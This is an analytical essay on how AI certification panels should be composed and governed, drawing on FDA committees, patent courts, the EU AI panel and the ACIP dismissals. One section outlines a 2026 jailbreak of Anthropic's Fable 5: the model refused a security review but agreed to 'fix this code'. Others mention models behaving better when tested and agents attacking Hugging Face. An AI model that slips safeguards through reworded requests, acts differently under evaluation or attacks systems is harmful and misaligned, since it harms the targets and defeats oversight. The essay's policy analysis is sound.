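The FDA departs from its advisory committees' recommendations fairly seldom. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of them, more often when the committee was divided. In three-quarters of these departures, the agency was more restrictive than the committee. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023)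 looked only at drugs, from 2010 to 2021, and found that the agency agreed with the committee in 88% of cases. The FDA approved 97% of the drugs that a committee favoured, but also about a third of those that a committee opposed, which makes the agency look more permissive than its advisers. The studies cover different products and count agreement differently, so I would not use either to predict whether the FDA will be stricter or more lenient than its advisers.

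Disagreement doesn't show who was right, either. In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. One large trial had suggested a benefit and a near-identical one had not. Ten of the 11 voting members rejected the favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June because it reduced plaques in the brain. Three committee members resigned, and Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024. The committee's judgement looks sound in hindsight, but the officials who overruled it were specialists too, and some of the FDA's own statisticians had agreed with the committee.

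A clearer case of a generalist overruling specialists came in December 2011, when the FDA was ready to let girls under 17 buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary and a former state governor, overruled the agency, arguing that the data did not cover the youngest girls who might use the drug. In 2013 a federal judge, Edward Korman, found that her decision was politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and ordered the FDA to lift the restriction. Korman was also a generalist, but he could compare the secretary's reasons with the agency's written scientific findings instead of having only one official's word against another's.

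FDA advisory committees also provide evidence on whether experts favour companies that pay them. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers nearly 1,400 members who voted on drugs between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for its product as members with no ties. Members who sat on that company's advisory board and no competitor's had about five times the odds. If a member without ties had an even chance of voting yes, these figures would correspond to chances of roughly 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

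The direction of cause is uncertain, because a company may recruit advisers who already like its products. The effect on decisions may also be small. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings and found that excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed the outcome of any vote. I expect a larger effect in AI. There are only a few leading developers, so an expert's ties are more likely to be with just one of them, and a small panel has fewer unconflicted members to outvote the rest.

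### What a specialised court did to patents

FDA committees only advise, but the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit decides cases. In 1982, Congress gave it the patent appeals that regional courts had shared, because it wanted consistent rulings from judges who knew the subject. The court is only partly a specialist body, since it also hears other kinds of cases and many of its judges have no technical training. Still, its judges see far more patent cases than other appeal judges do.

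Henry and Turner (2006), in *The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's Impact on Patent Litigation*, compared decisions before and after the court was created and found that courts became much less likely to hold patents invalid. Critics think the new court came to favor patents too much, perhaps because it hears mainly from patent lawyers. Defenders reply that the older courts had been too hostile to patents, which was one reason for creating the new one. The comparison can't settle this, because nobody knows how many of the patents should have been upheld.

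Later decisions by the Supreme Court, whose judges are generalists, give the critics some support. In 2006, in *eBay v. MercExchange*, it unanimously rejected the Federal Circuit's practice of almost automatically barring infringers from using a patented invention. A year later, in *KSR v. Teleflex*, it unanimously rejected the Federal Circuit's rigid test for whether an invention was too obvious to patent. In both cases, the specialists had developed rules that departed from the wider law and had not corrected them.

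Experience didn't obviously help trial judges interpret patents. *Practice Makes Perfect?* (Schwartz, 2008) found that judges who had interpreted many patents were overturned about as often as judges who had interpreted few. Perhaps the judges failed to learn, or perhaps the Federal Circuit's rulings were too unpredictable to provide the stable environment that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for expertise. AI certifiers could face the same problem if the body that reviews their decisions is inconsistent.

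A specialist certifier should therefore expect someone outside the field to review its rules from time to time, even if that person never works on individual applications.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026, US officials forced two AI models off the market within days of their release. Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners doing defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

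Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought the news to the government. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays Politico's different account, in which Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. On 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then ordered it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

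For technical advice, the officials had Amazon's report and Anthropic's objections. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had helped to test Fable 5 before release and had approved it. But The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials complained Anthropic had gone ahead without explicit approval. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* names seven officials who took part in the talks before the order, including Lutnick, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. None was from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's own testing body, though officials may have consulted it privately. CAISI's known involvement came after the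 order, when it evaluated the old and new safeguards during the talks to restore access, as Skye Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*.

A specialist would have asked what the jailbreak gave an attacker that older models did not. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, who appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's report. By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5 software with known or deliberately planted weaknesses. The model refused to review it for security problems but agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its fixes into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris said this should never have triggered an export control.

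Anthropic later ran the comparison, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that many weaker models found the same weaknesses. Amazon's report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and Moussouris had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Mowshowitz proposed a more demanding test, using real, unpatched software with an exploitable weakness that Mythos had found but weaker models could not. Testers would see whether an attacker using the Fable jailbreak got further than one using the weaker models. That would measure the danger directly, whichever side was right about Amazon's examples.

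The officials' decision can still be defended. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and an elected government can properly decide how much of that risk to accept. A harmless jailbreak could also be a warning of a harmful one, and officials can't always wait for a complete study. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a strongly critical article from a think tank opposed to the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate.

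But the government's fear depended on a belief about what the jailbreak made possible, and none of these accounts shows that an independent specialist had checked that belief. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed thresholds. The legal basis was also doubtful. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that export controls regulate transfers across borders, whereas these models stay in the United States and foreigners use them remotely.

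The order also tests the claim that officials are more accountable. More than 80 security executives and experts protested within two days, and the government lifted the last of the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter to block Amazon's method. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Officials did reverse themselves within three weeks, but through negotiation and expert pressure rather than a vote or a court ruling. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official responsible for export controls, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated the risks of ad hoc policymaking, according to CyberScoop. In August the administration finalised a framework for reviewing new models but reportedly declined to publish it. Officials whose standards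 are secret are hardly more accountable than a panel of statisticians. The Center for American Progress objects that the public is left without the rules, and it wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts.

### Dividing the decision

The usual compromise is for specialists to find the facts and for accountable officials to decide how much risk is acceptable. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a formal version, later known as the science court, in *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment* (1967). Scientists on each side of a dispute would argue their case and question each other. Scientists from neighbouring fields, with no stake in the outcome, would then publish findings of fact, and politicians would decide what to do.

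The design is clever in its choice of judges, who know enough science to follow the argument but work in a different field from the people making it. In the ranking case, a statistician who works on aircraft safety might judge between the developer's statisticians and the hospital's.

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued that American agencies spent huge sums on tiny risks while neglecting larger ones, partly because each agency saw only its own subject. He proposed a small group of elite civil servants who would rotate through health and environmental agencies, Congress and the White House budget office. They would learn enough science to question specialists and enough about government to compare risks across fields. Such officials could notice that a hospital was spending a fortune to fix the last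 few ranking errors while its patients caught infections. But they would also be well insulated from politics, which weakens the accountability that is supposed to justify having officials decide.

Recent American proposals for AI follow Kantrowitz's line more closely. Under Fathom's plan, governments set the outcomes that AI systems must achieve, and licensed experts verify whether they do. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 calls for a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, but it disclaims any power to require a licence, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* explains. Specialists could use the benchmark to establish what a model can do, but an accountable body would still have to decide what to do next. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department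 acted on a jailbreak report rather than the benchmark.

### Where facts and values cannot be separated

The science court never became a permanent institution. In the late 1970s, Minnesota's governor proposed one to settle whether a high-voltage power line endangered health. The farmers who opposed the line also wanted the court to consider whether the line was needed, but the two sides could not agree on terms, and the court never sat. The farmers' objection had merit, because the governor's choice of factual question had already left out much of what they cared about. Whoever writes the requirements for an AI certificate has the same power, as the children missing from the ranking system showed.

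Some factual questions are also impractical to test. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg calculated that researchers would need about eight billion mice to detect, with 95% confidence, a half-per-cent rise in mutations from a very low dose of radiation. Scientists can still give an opinion on such questions, but it will partly reflect their view of how cautious to be without direct evidence. Much of the current argument about catastrophic risk from AI is probably like this.

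Even when a test is possible, somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. The earlier calculation for the ranking system used 95% confidence, which required 598 critically ill patients with no misses. The choice of confidence level determines how often the certifier will approve unsafe systems and how often it will reject safe ones. A system that misses only one patient in 1,000 is five times as safe as the limit requires, but it could still miss one during the trial and fail.

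| Confidence demanded | Critically ill patients needed, with no misses | Chance that the much safer system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 460 | 63% |
| 95% | 598 | 55% |
| 99% | 919 | 40% |

At 95% confidence, the certifier would refuse this very good system almost half the time. A larger trial that tolerated a few misses would reduce both kinds of error, but it would cost more and take longer, leaving patients without the system in the meantime. A statistician can calculate every number in the table, but statistical expertise provides no basis for choosing a row.

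Values can even affect the raw data. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), by the philosopher of science Heather Douglas, describes three groups of pathologists who examined slides of liver tissue from the same rats, which had been exposed to the toxic chemical dioxin, and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who fears missing a cancer will tend to count a borderline case as a tumour, while one who fears needless regulation will tend not to. Physicians who decide which past patients were in danger, so that testers can score the ranking system, will face the same choice hundreds of times.

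Similarly, Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, because this "safety margin" makes it less likely that a harmful one gets through. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The new filter blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, but it also stopped more ordinary programming work. CAISI could measure both effects, but its measurements could not determine how much lost programming work was acceptable to prevent an attack. There was also no agreed standard for when a jailbreak was serious enough for a government to act.

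A certifier can still divide the work between specialists and generalists if it accepts that the division won't be clean. Before testing starts, specialists should show the generalists the consequences of each possible threshold, such as missed heart attacks and extra hours of waiting. The generalists then choose a threshold, publicly and in writing. Two physicians should label the borderline patients separately, without knowing how the system ranked them, and report how often they disagreed. The generalists also need to know if changing those labels would change the result.

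After the tests, I would let the specialists make the final decision on whether the system met the requirement. Officials could still refuse to allow its use for other reasons, or suspend it for a few days in an emergency while someone competent checks the facts. If they want to allow a system that has failed, as they might in a region short of doctors, they can grant a licence or an exemption under their own names and explain why, but they should not be able to call the system certified.

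## Composing the panel and setting its voting rule

If specialists decide whether the ranking system met its requirement, the certifier has to choose them, set how many must agree, and decide who can remove them. Anyone who controls these choices can change the outcome without altering the tests.

### The knowledge a panel needs

The easiest way to choose a panel is to start with the ways a system could fail, then look for people who would notice each failure. For the ranking system, the main worry is that some patients could wait too long. For a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models), the worry is what an attacker could do with it and what it might do on its own.

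| Field | What a member would check in the ranking system | What a member would check in a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Whether the test cases were also in the training data | Whether the model recognises tests and behaves better during them |
| Security | Whether an outsider could alter the patient records it reads | Whether attackers can get round the safeguards or steal the model |
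| Field of use | Which past patients were really in danger | Whether the model's answers would help someone make a weapon or break into a network |
| Statistics | Whether the sample supports the claimed error rate | How much weeks of harmless behaviour prove about rare failures |
| Human factors (how people work with machines) | Whether tired nurses accept rankings they should question | Whether staff read an agent's actions before approving them |
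| Experience of those affected | Whether patients who speak through a relative get a fair ranking | What an intrusion by an agent costs its victims |

A panel can cover six fields with fewer than six people, since a statistician who has worked in hospitals may cover two of them. A frontier model usually needs a larger panel because each danger is a separate subject, and a biologist, for example, can't tell whether an attack on a bank's network is new.

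Patients and other affected people contribute most before testing starts, when the panel decides whom to include in the trial and which mistakes count. They have no advantage in checking statistics, so a certifier could give them a full vote on the test plan and a right to question the findings, but leave the statistical checks to members who can do them.

### Standing boards and panels for a single case

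A standing board keeps its members for years, so it can treat similar applicants alike and learn from certificates that turned out badly. The United States chose this model for vaccines in 1964, when the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) replaced ad hoc committees. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) attributes the change to the growing number of vaccines and the increasing complexity of vaccine policy. A panel formed for one case can match the case more closely, and applicants can't cultivate its members years in advance. But whoever picks the panel can choose people whose opinions are already known.

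The number and variety of applications should probably determine whether a certifier uses a standing board. A certifier that expects forty similar ranking systems should have one, because its members will see enough cases and outcomes to get better at the job. Frontier models arrive less often, and each may need an expert in capabilities its predecessor lacked. A permanent chair and statistician could review these models with specialists who join for one case.

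The European Union has combined the two approaches in its scientific panel on AI. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It does not certify anything, but a certifier could borrow much of its design. On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed 60 experts with experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. For each task, the Commission consults the panel's chair and can then name a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors.

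This gives the Commission a wide choice of experts but also lets it choose the three people who examine each case. A certifier could reduce that influence by listing every member with the right expertise and no conflict of interest, then drawing three names by lot.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose five specialists decide by majority vote whether a system met its requirement. If each is right 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Under the same conditions, the majority of nine generalists who are each right 60% of the time is right only 73% of the time. It would take about 60 of these generalists to match the five specialists.

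The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that larger panels do better if each member is right more than half the time, and worse if each is right less than half the time. If a polished application tends to mislead panel members, adding more members makes the decision worse.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that members' mistakes are independent. Emergency physicians who all treat the recorded diagnosis as the truth will overlook the same patients. Suppose a shared mistaken premise misleads all five specialists in 15% of cases, but each is right 80% of the time overall. Each must then be right in 94% of the remaining cases (0.80 divided by 0.85), where the majority is almost never wrong. The panel is therefore right about 85% of the time, which is little better than one member alone. A panel of a hundred would do no better, because the extra members would share the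 premise. A certifier will rarely know how often a shared mistake misleads its own panel.

Replacing one of the five with an outsider doesn't solve this, since the outsider would lose the vote four to one. The outsider must be able to persuade the others or demand a test.

Shared tools can cause the same problem. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face covered about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the messages. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that its output was deceptive. If five panel members all relied on that model's summary, their votes would depend on a single reading of the evidence.

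A certifier can protect some of its panel members' independence with little effort. Each member should write down a finding and reasons before the panel meets, because people who hear the most senior member first may simply agree. At least one member should work from the raw records when preparing their finding.

The arithmetic also assumes that every member can answer the question, which is often untrue of a mixed panel. If only the security tester understands how an outsider could alter the patient records, the other four members can outvote the one who found the problem. A safer rule is for the members competent in each requirement to make a separate finding on it, and for the panel to issue the certificate only if every finding is favourable.

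### How many votes a certificate should require

The voting rule determines which kind of mistake the panel makes more often. The table keeps the five independent specialists, each wrong 20% of the time, and changes only the number of votes needed to certify.

| Votes needed | Chance that an unsafe system passes | Chance that a safe system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26% |
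| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring a unanimous vote almost eliminates unsafe approvals, but it also rejects two-thirds of the safe systems. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how many of the systems submitted are unsafe.

Suppose half of all applicants are unsafe. Systems that win a 3–2 vote will then include one unsafe system for every four safe ones, so requiring a fourth vote makes sense if certifying an unsafe system is more than four times as bad as refusing a safe one. Systems that win 4–1 will include one unsafe system for every 64 safe ones, so requiring unanimity makes sense only if certifying an unsafe system is more than 64 times as bad. If only one applicant in ten is unsafe, the two thresholds rise to 36 and 576.

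Refusing the ranking system does little harm if nurses already rank patients well by hand, but much more in a department so short of nurses that patients wait an hour before anyone assesses them. The generalists who choose the error limit should also choose the voting rule, because both depend on how they weigh these harms.

For a frontier model that might help someone start an epidemic, an unsafe approval could easily be more than 576 times as bad as a wrong refusal. A shared error removes most of the benefit of requiring unanimity, even though this difference in harm seems to favour it. If the mistaken premise misleads all five members on 15% of unsafe systems, majority rule approves 15.2% of unsafe systems and a unanimity rule approves 15.0%. The certifier would do better to pay for a different kind of test than to require more votes from people who think alike.

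Requiring separate findings also makes refusals more common. If a safe system needs six favourable findings, and each independently goes wrong 5.8% of the time, the system will be refused 30% of the time. That may be tolerable if the developer can fix a specific problem and resubmit, but resubmission also gives an unsafe system another chance. If its developer could submit it unchanged to five fresh panels, each deciding by majority, at least one would pass it 26% of the time. A second panel should therefore receive the first panel's reasons, and the developer should have to show what has changed.

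A lower voting threshold suits steps that do little harm if they turn out to be unnecessary. On the EU panel, a third of the members (20 of the current 60) can authorise a request for the European Commission to demand documents from a company. A "qualified alert", a formal warning about a general-purpose model, needs a majority of 31. The Commission justifies the higher threshold by the possible consequences for the company.

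An alert needs the support of a majority of all 60 members, so members who don't vote make it harder to issue. If 15 members don't vote, 31 of the other 45, or 69%, must support the alert. The panel can adopt a "silence procedure", which usually counts members who do not object as agreeing, but this risks treating inattention as expert support.

Another weakness of the EU rules is that only the rapporteur and contributors may see documents that a company supplies in response to a request. If an alert relied on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 members voting for it would not have read them and would have to trust the account of those who had. The restriction protects confidentiality, but it makes a shared mistake more likely. A certifier could let a few more members read the documents in a secure room and have one of them argue against the rapporteur's conclusion.

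A sensible compromise is to let any single member delay a certificate's approval with a written objection that names the test needed to settle it. If five members each err independently 20% of the time, at least one would wrongly object to a safe system in 67% of cases, so an objection should lead to a test rather than a refusal. The panel could then vote after seeing the result. If no test could settle the objection, the certificate should say so.

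### Appointment, terms and removal

Under *Article 68* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission must choose panel members for their up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI. Candidates apply through a public call that states the criteria. The implementing regulation caps the panel at 60 members and calls for a mix of disciplines, including knowledge of the fields where people use AI and, where appropriate, of fundamental rights.

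Nationality also affects who gets a seat. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, gets one to three seats if a qualified person applies. With 30 countries, the one-seat minimum can fill half the panel before anyone compares candidates from different countries. As a useful safeguard, the Commission may depart from these limits if the panel would otherwise lack important expertise. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries, so up to a fifth can come from elsewhere.

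During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could compromise their independence. The panel's secretariat publishes their names, CVs and declarations of interest. If a member breaks the independence or confidentiality rules, the Commission may dismiss them and appoint a replacement from a reserve list. The regulation provides no power to dismiss a member for an unwelcome opinion.

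The panel's independence is weaker at renewal. Members' two-year terms all end together, so in 2028 the Commission could drop everyone who had annoyed it without dismissing anybody. A member who wants another term may also be reluctant to support an alert that the Commission would find awkward. The Commission has less need to control this panel's membership because the AI Office can close an alert without acting on it. But a panel that decides on certificates would be safer with longer, non-renewable terms. Expertise in AI dates quickly, but the board can consult people with newer expertise on individual cases.

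### How the US vaccine committee lost its members

On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines, and most private insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends. The health department, HHS (2025), said the committee would no longer be a "rubber stamp" for industry, but named no member with a conflict of interest. It also complained that the previous administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, so the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028.

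That complaint has some merit. A government that fills most of a panel shortly before an election gives its successor a strong motive to clear it out. If nine members served six-year terms, with three seats opening every two years, each new government could make some appointments on a known schedule but would have to wait to appoint a majority.

Kennedy named the first replacements two days after the dismissals. In December the new committee voted 8–3 to make hepatitis B vaccination an individual decision for babies whose mothers had tested negative. Medical societies had already sued by January 2026, when officials cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee.

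Murphy (2026), a federal judge, found in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that both the new appointments and the January changes were probably unlawful. Federal law requires advisory committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints and of the skills their work demands. Murphy reviewed each member and found that only six of the 15 appeared to have any meaningful experience with vaccines. Those six included two recent appointees whom Murphy assumed to be qualified because they joined after the medical societies had asked for the order.

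The others included a doctor who had practised emergency medicine for more than 40 years and a transplant surgeon with more than 120 publications. The government argued that the members had advanced degrees and a wide range of clinical and research experience. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields but pointed out that the committee's subject was vaccines.

An AI certifier could make the same mistake by appointing a famous machine-learning researcher who has never tested medical software. It should list the skills it needs before it looks at candidates, and publish which member supplies each one. ACIP's usual selection process took about two years and included a broad call for candidates, references and a review by a steering committee. Even on Murphy's most generous reading, the new process took less than four months. Two years is too slow for AI, but a certifier can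 move faster and still hold a public call for candidates.

Murphy blocked 13 of the appointees and suspended the committee's disputed votes and the January changes. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that by 6 October the committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The government appealed only the block on the appointees, arguing that it prevented the committee from working. At the appeal hearing, Chief Judge David Barron objected that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed that block. A court may therefore be able to identify a badly chosen panel but have no good way to replace it.

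Patients bear some of the cost of the delay. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who paid $40 for a newly approved flu vaccine because his insurer would not cover it without an ACIP recommendation. For many insurance plans, a one-month delay in a recommendation, from December 2026 to January 2027, could postpone mandatory coverage by a year, from January 2028 to January 2029. Medical societies now publish their own recommendations, but Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, said at a conference covered by the IDSA Reporter that they lack the resources to replace the committee.

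An AI certifier needs a rule for the same situation. Members could stay until qualified successors take over, and existing certificates could remain valid for a few months unless there was new evidence of danger. New applications would still have to wait, because letting officials issue certificates without the panel would give them a reason to leave its seats empty.

A government can also keep a panel but reduce its role. The IDSA Reporter describes a June 2026 charter that narrowed ACIP's role in recommending vaccines. A law that creates a certification panel should therefore specify which decisions require the panel's finding, so that officials cannot remove that requirement by rewriting a charter.

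American law limits how far Congress can protect members of a federal panel from dismissal. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the appointment of another expert health panel, the US Preventive Services Task Force. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc* (2025), the Court relied on the secretary's power to dismiss its members at will and review their recommendations before they take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that a year later the Court struck down a law that let presidents remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause. Similar protection for a federal board that could refuse AI certificates would probably be open to the same challenge.

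Staggered terms would not stop a president from dismissing such a board, but they would weaken the excuse that an earlier government had captured it. Congress could also require a public explanation for each dismissal and specify the skills the panel must have, and courts could enforce both requirements. A private certifier is harder for a government to purge, but the government can still stop recognising it.

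Elected officials who want to allow more risk can openly raise the limit from one missed patient in 200 to one in 100. If they instead replace the physicians who decide which patients were in danger, they may get the same result without changing the published limit.

### Publishing reasons and dissents

Written findings helped Judge Korman review the Plan B decision. In the vaccine case, the officials had no adequate reason for bypassing the committee. That counted against them, and Murphy did not have to decide how many vaccines children need.

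The EU secretariat must publish the scientific panel's opinions unless this would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests. The list of documents it must publish does not include vote counts or dissents. A certifier should publish both, because a narrow vote is much weaker evidence than a unanimous one. If half of all applicants are unsafe, and five independent members are each right 80% of the time, a 3–2 decision has an 80% chance of being right, the same as one member's judgment. A 5–0 decision has a 99.9% chance, but that figure would be far too high if the members shared a mistaken premise.

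A hospital can't learn from the vote count alone what worried the minority. ACIP's three dissenters on hepatitis B could have objected to the evidence, to the wording or to changing the recommendation at all. Someone who votes against certifying the ranking system should name the patients it may fail and the result that would settle the doubt. The hospital can then watch for those failures. If they occur, the certifier will know whose warning it ignored. After a few dozen cases, it can start to measure how often each member is right instead of assuming 80%.

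## Setting qualification requirements for certifiers

It takes a few dozen cases to learn how often an examiner is right. Until a new certifier has that record, qualification requirements must substitute for it. These are the conditions of competence or independence that a person or organisation must meet to certify. If they are too loose, examiners will overlook the patients who went home with undetected heart attacks, but if they are too strict, hardly anyone will be qualified to examine the ranking system.

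### Requirements on people and on organisations

Qualification requirements should cover both individual assessors and the organisations they work for. Competence mostly belongs to individuals, so a certifier with excellent procedures can still send a novice to examine a ranking system. But even a brilliant security tester who works alone has nobody to catch mistakes, whereas an organisation can assign the right people to a case, have a colleague check their work, keep the evidence secure and pay compensation for negligence.

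Independence matters for both individual examiners and the certifying organisation. A statistician who examines a system may own shares in its developer. If the certifier also sells advice to the developer, its managers have a reason to want a favourable result even when none of its examiners do.

An organisation can also lose its competence when one person leaves. If the certifier's only emergency physician resigns, its procedures and insurance stay the same, but it can no longer tell which patients were in danger. An organisation's qualification should therefore name the people whose expertise it relies on, and the certifier should stop accepting ranking systems until it has replaced the physician.

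### Four ways to prove competence

A credential is good evidence of current competence when the subject changes slowly. A medical licence is good evidence that a physician can recognise a heart attack in a patient's records, because heart attacks look much as they did ten years ago. A machine-learning degree from 2022 shows that its holder can learn the field, but the course could not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

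Someone with years of experience has seen ordinary cases and some unusual ones. But requiring ten years of testing AI agents would exclude everyone, while requiring ten years in software would admit many people who have never tested a model. People also learn little from experience without feedback, as Kahneman and Klein found, and an auditor may never learn which certified systems later failed.

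A certifier can instead require its examiners to follow an approved method, such as checking on every trial patient 30 days after the visit. This makes results comparable and lets less experienced staff do good work. An approved method suits the ranking trial because the statistics will be much the same next year. For frontier models, Brundage and colleagues warn that standards can take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. An examiner can then follow an approved method perfectly and find nothing because the method no longer works. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to keep some loosely structured attempts to break a model, which can reveal failures that nobody has written a test for.

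The most direct way for a certifier to test candidates' competence is to give them cases with known answers and count how many they get right. Candidates can pass this exam without formal training, and academic rank or fame doesn't guarantee a pass. But the certifier knows the answers only for faults that it planted or that someone has already found, so the exam can also fall behind the technology.

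The certifier can choose what proof of competence to require based on how fast each subject changes. A licence is probably enough for the physician, and a degree and a sample analysis are probably enough for the statistician. Anyone who tests models for hidden behaviour or security weaknesses should have to show recent results.

### What existing standards ask for

ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems. India's accreditation board for certification bodies (NABCB) reproduces the standard's clauses in its checklist for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Under the standard, each certifier sets its own competence criteria for every type of management system, technical area and job. It must show that its methods for assessing people work, and a competent evaluator must watch each new auditor conduct an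 audit. The evaluator can see whether the auditor asks good questions but may not know what the auditor missed.

The certifier must then keep monitoring its auditors through on-site observation, reviews of their reports, and feedback from clients or the market. Clients can identify an auditor who arrives unprepared, but they may also complain about one who did the job well, such as the auditor who found the missing heart attack patients.

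ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. Jacobs and colleagues explain that Europe's association of accreditors prefers this standard when a notified body checks an AI system under the AI Act's own procedure, which covers both the system's technical documentation and the developer's quality management. For some machinery, boats and radio equipment, the association prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1 but expects auditors to know enough about the product to make professional judgements about its requirements. Requiring this knowledge is sensible, because a certifier that audits only management systems might have nobody who could tell whether 600 patients were enough.

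Neither standard is specific to AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025) justifies it by pointing to the particular problems that AI raises in ethics, data quality, risk and transparency, which call for specialised knowledge. According to the NABCB checklist, each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
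- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- at least ten days of management-system auditing, or three such audits, in the last five years.

Auditors must also keep their knowledge up to date. Even so, a data-protection officer with a year on AI projects, a three-day course and a few information-security audits could meet these minimums without having found a fault in an AI model. This background may be enough to audit for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it would be a poor basis for judging the ranking system's accuracy.

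The standard sets stricter requirements for the audit team. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and auditing, but members can share the technical knowledge of the activity they are auditing. Together, they must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system. A certifier could test this by giving the team the records of a past incident and asking it to find the cause.

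The person who makes the final decision can be more of a generalist, as long as a different employee with an auditor's qualifications reviews the audit report. The decision then depends mostly on the reviewer, so the certifier should record the reviewer's name.

An audit team leader is supposed to have worked under someone who has conducted three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but when the field was new, hardly anyone had. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore allows three information-security audits to count instead until the end of 2027, two years after the year it was published. A buyer could reasonably ask a certifier which kind of audit its team leader had done.

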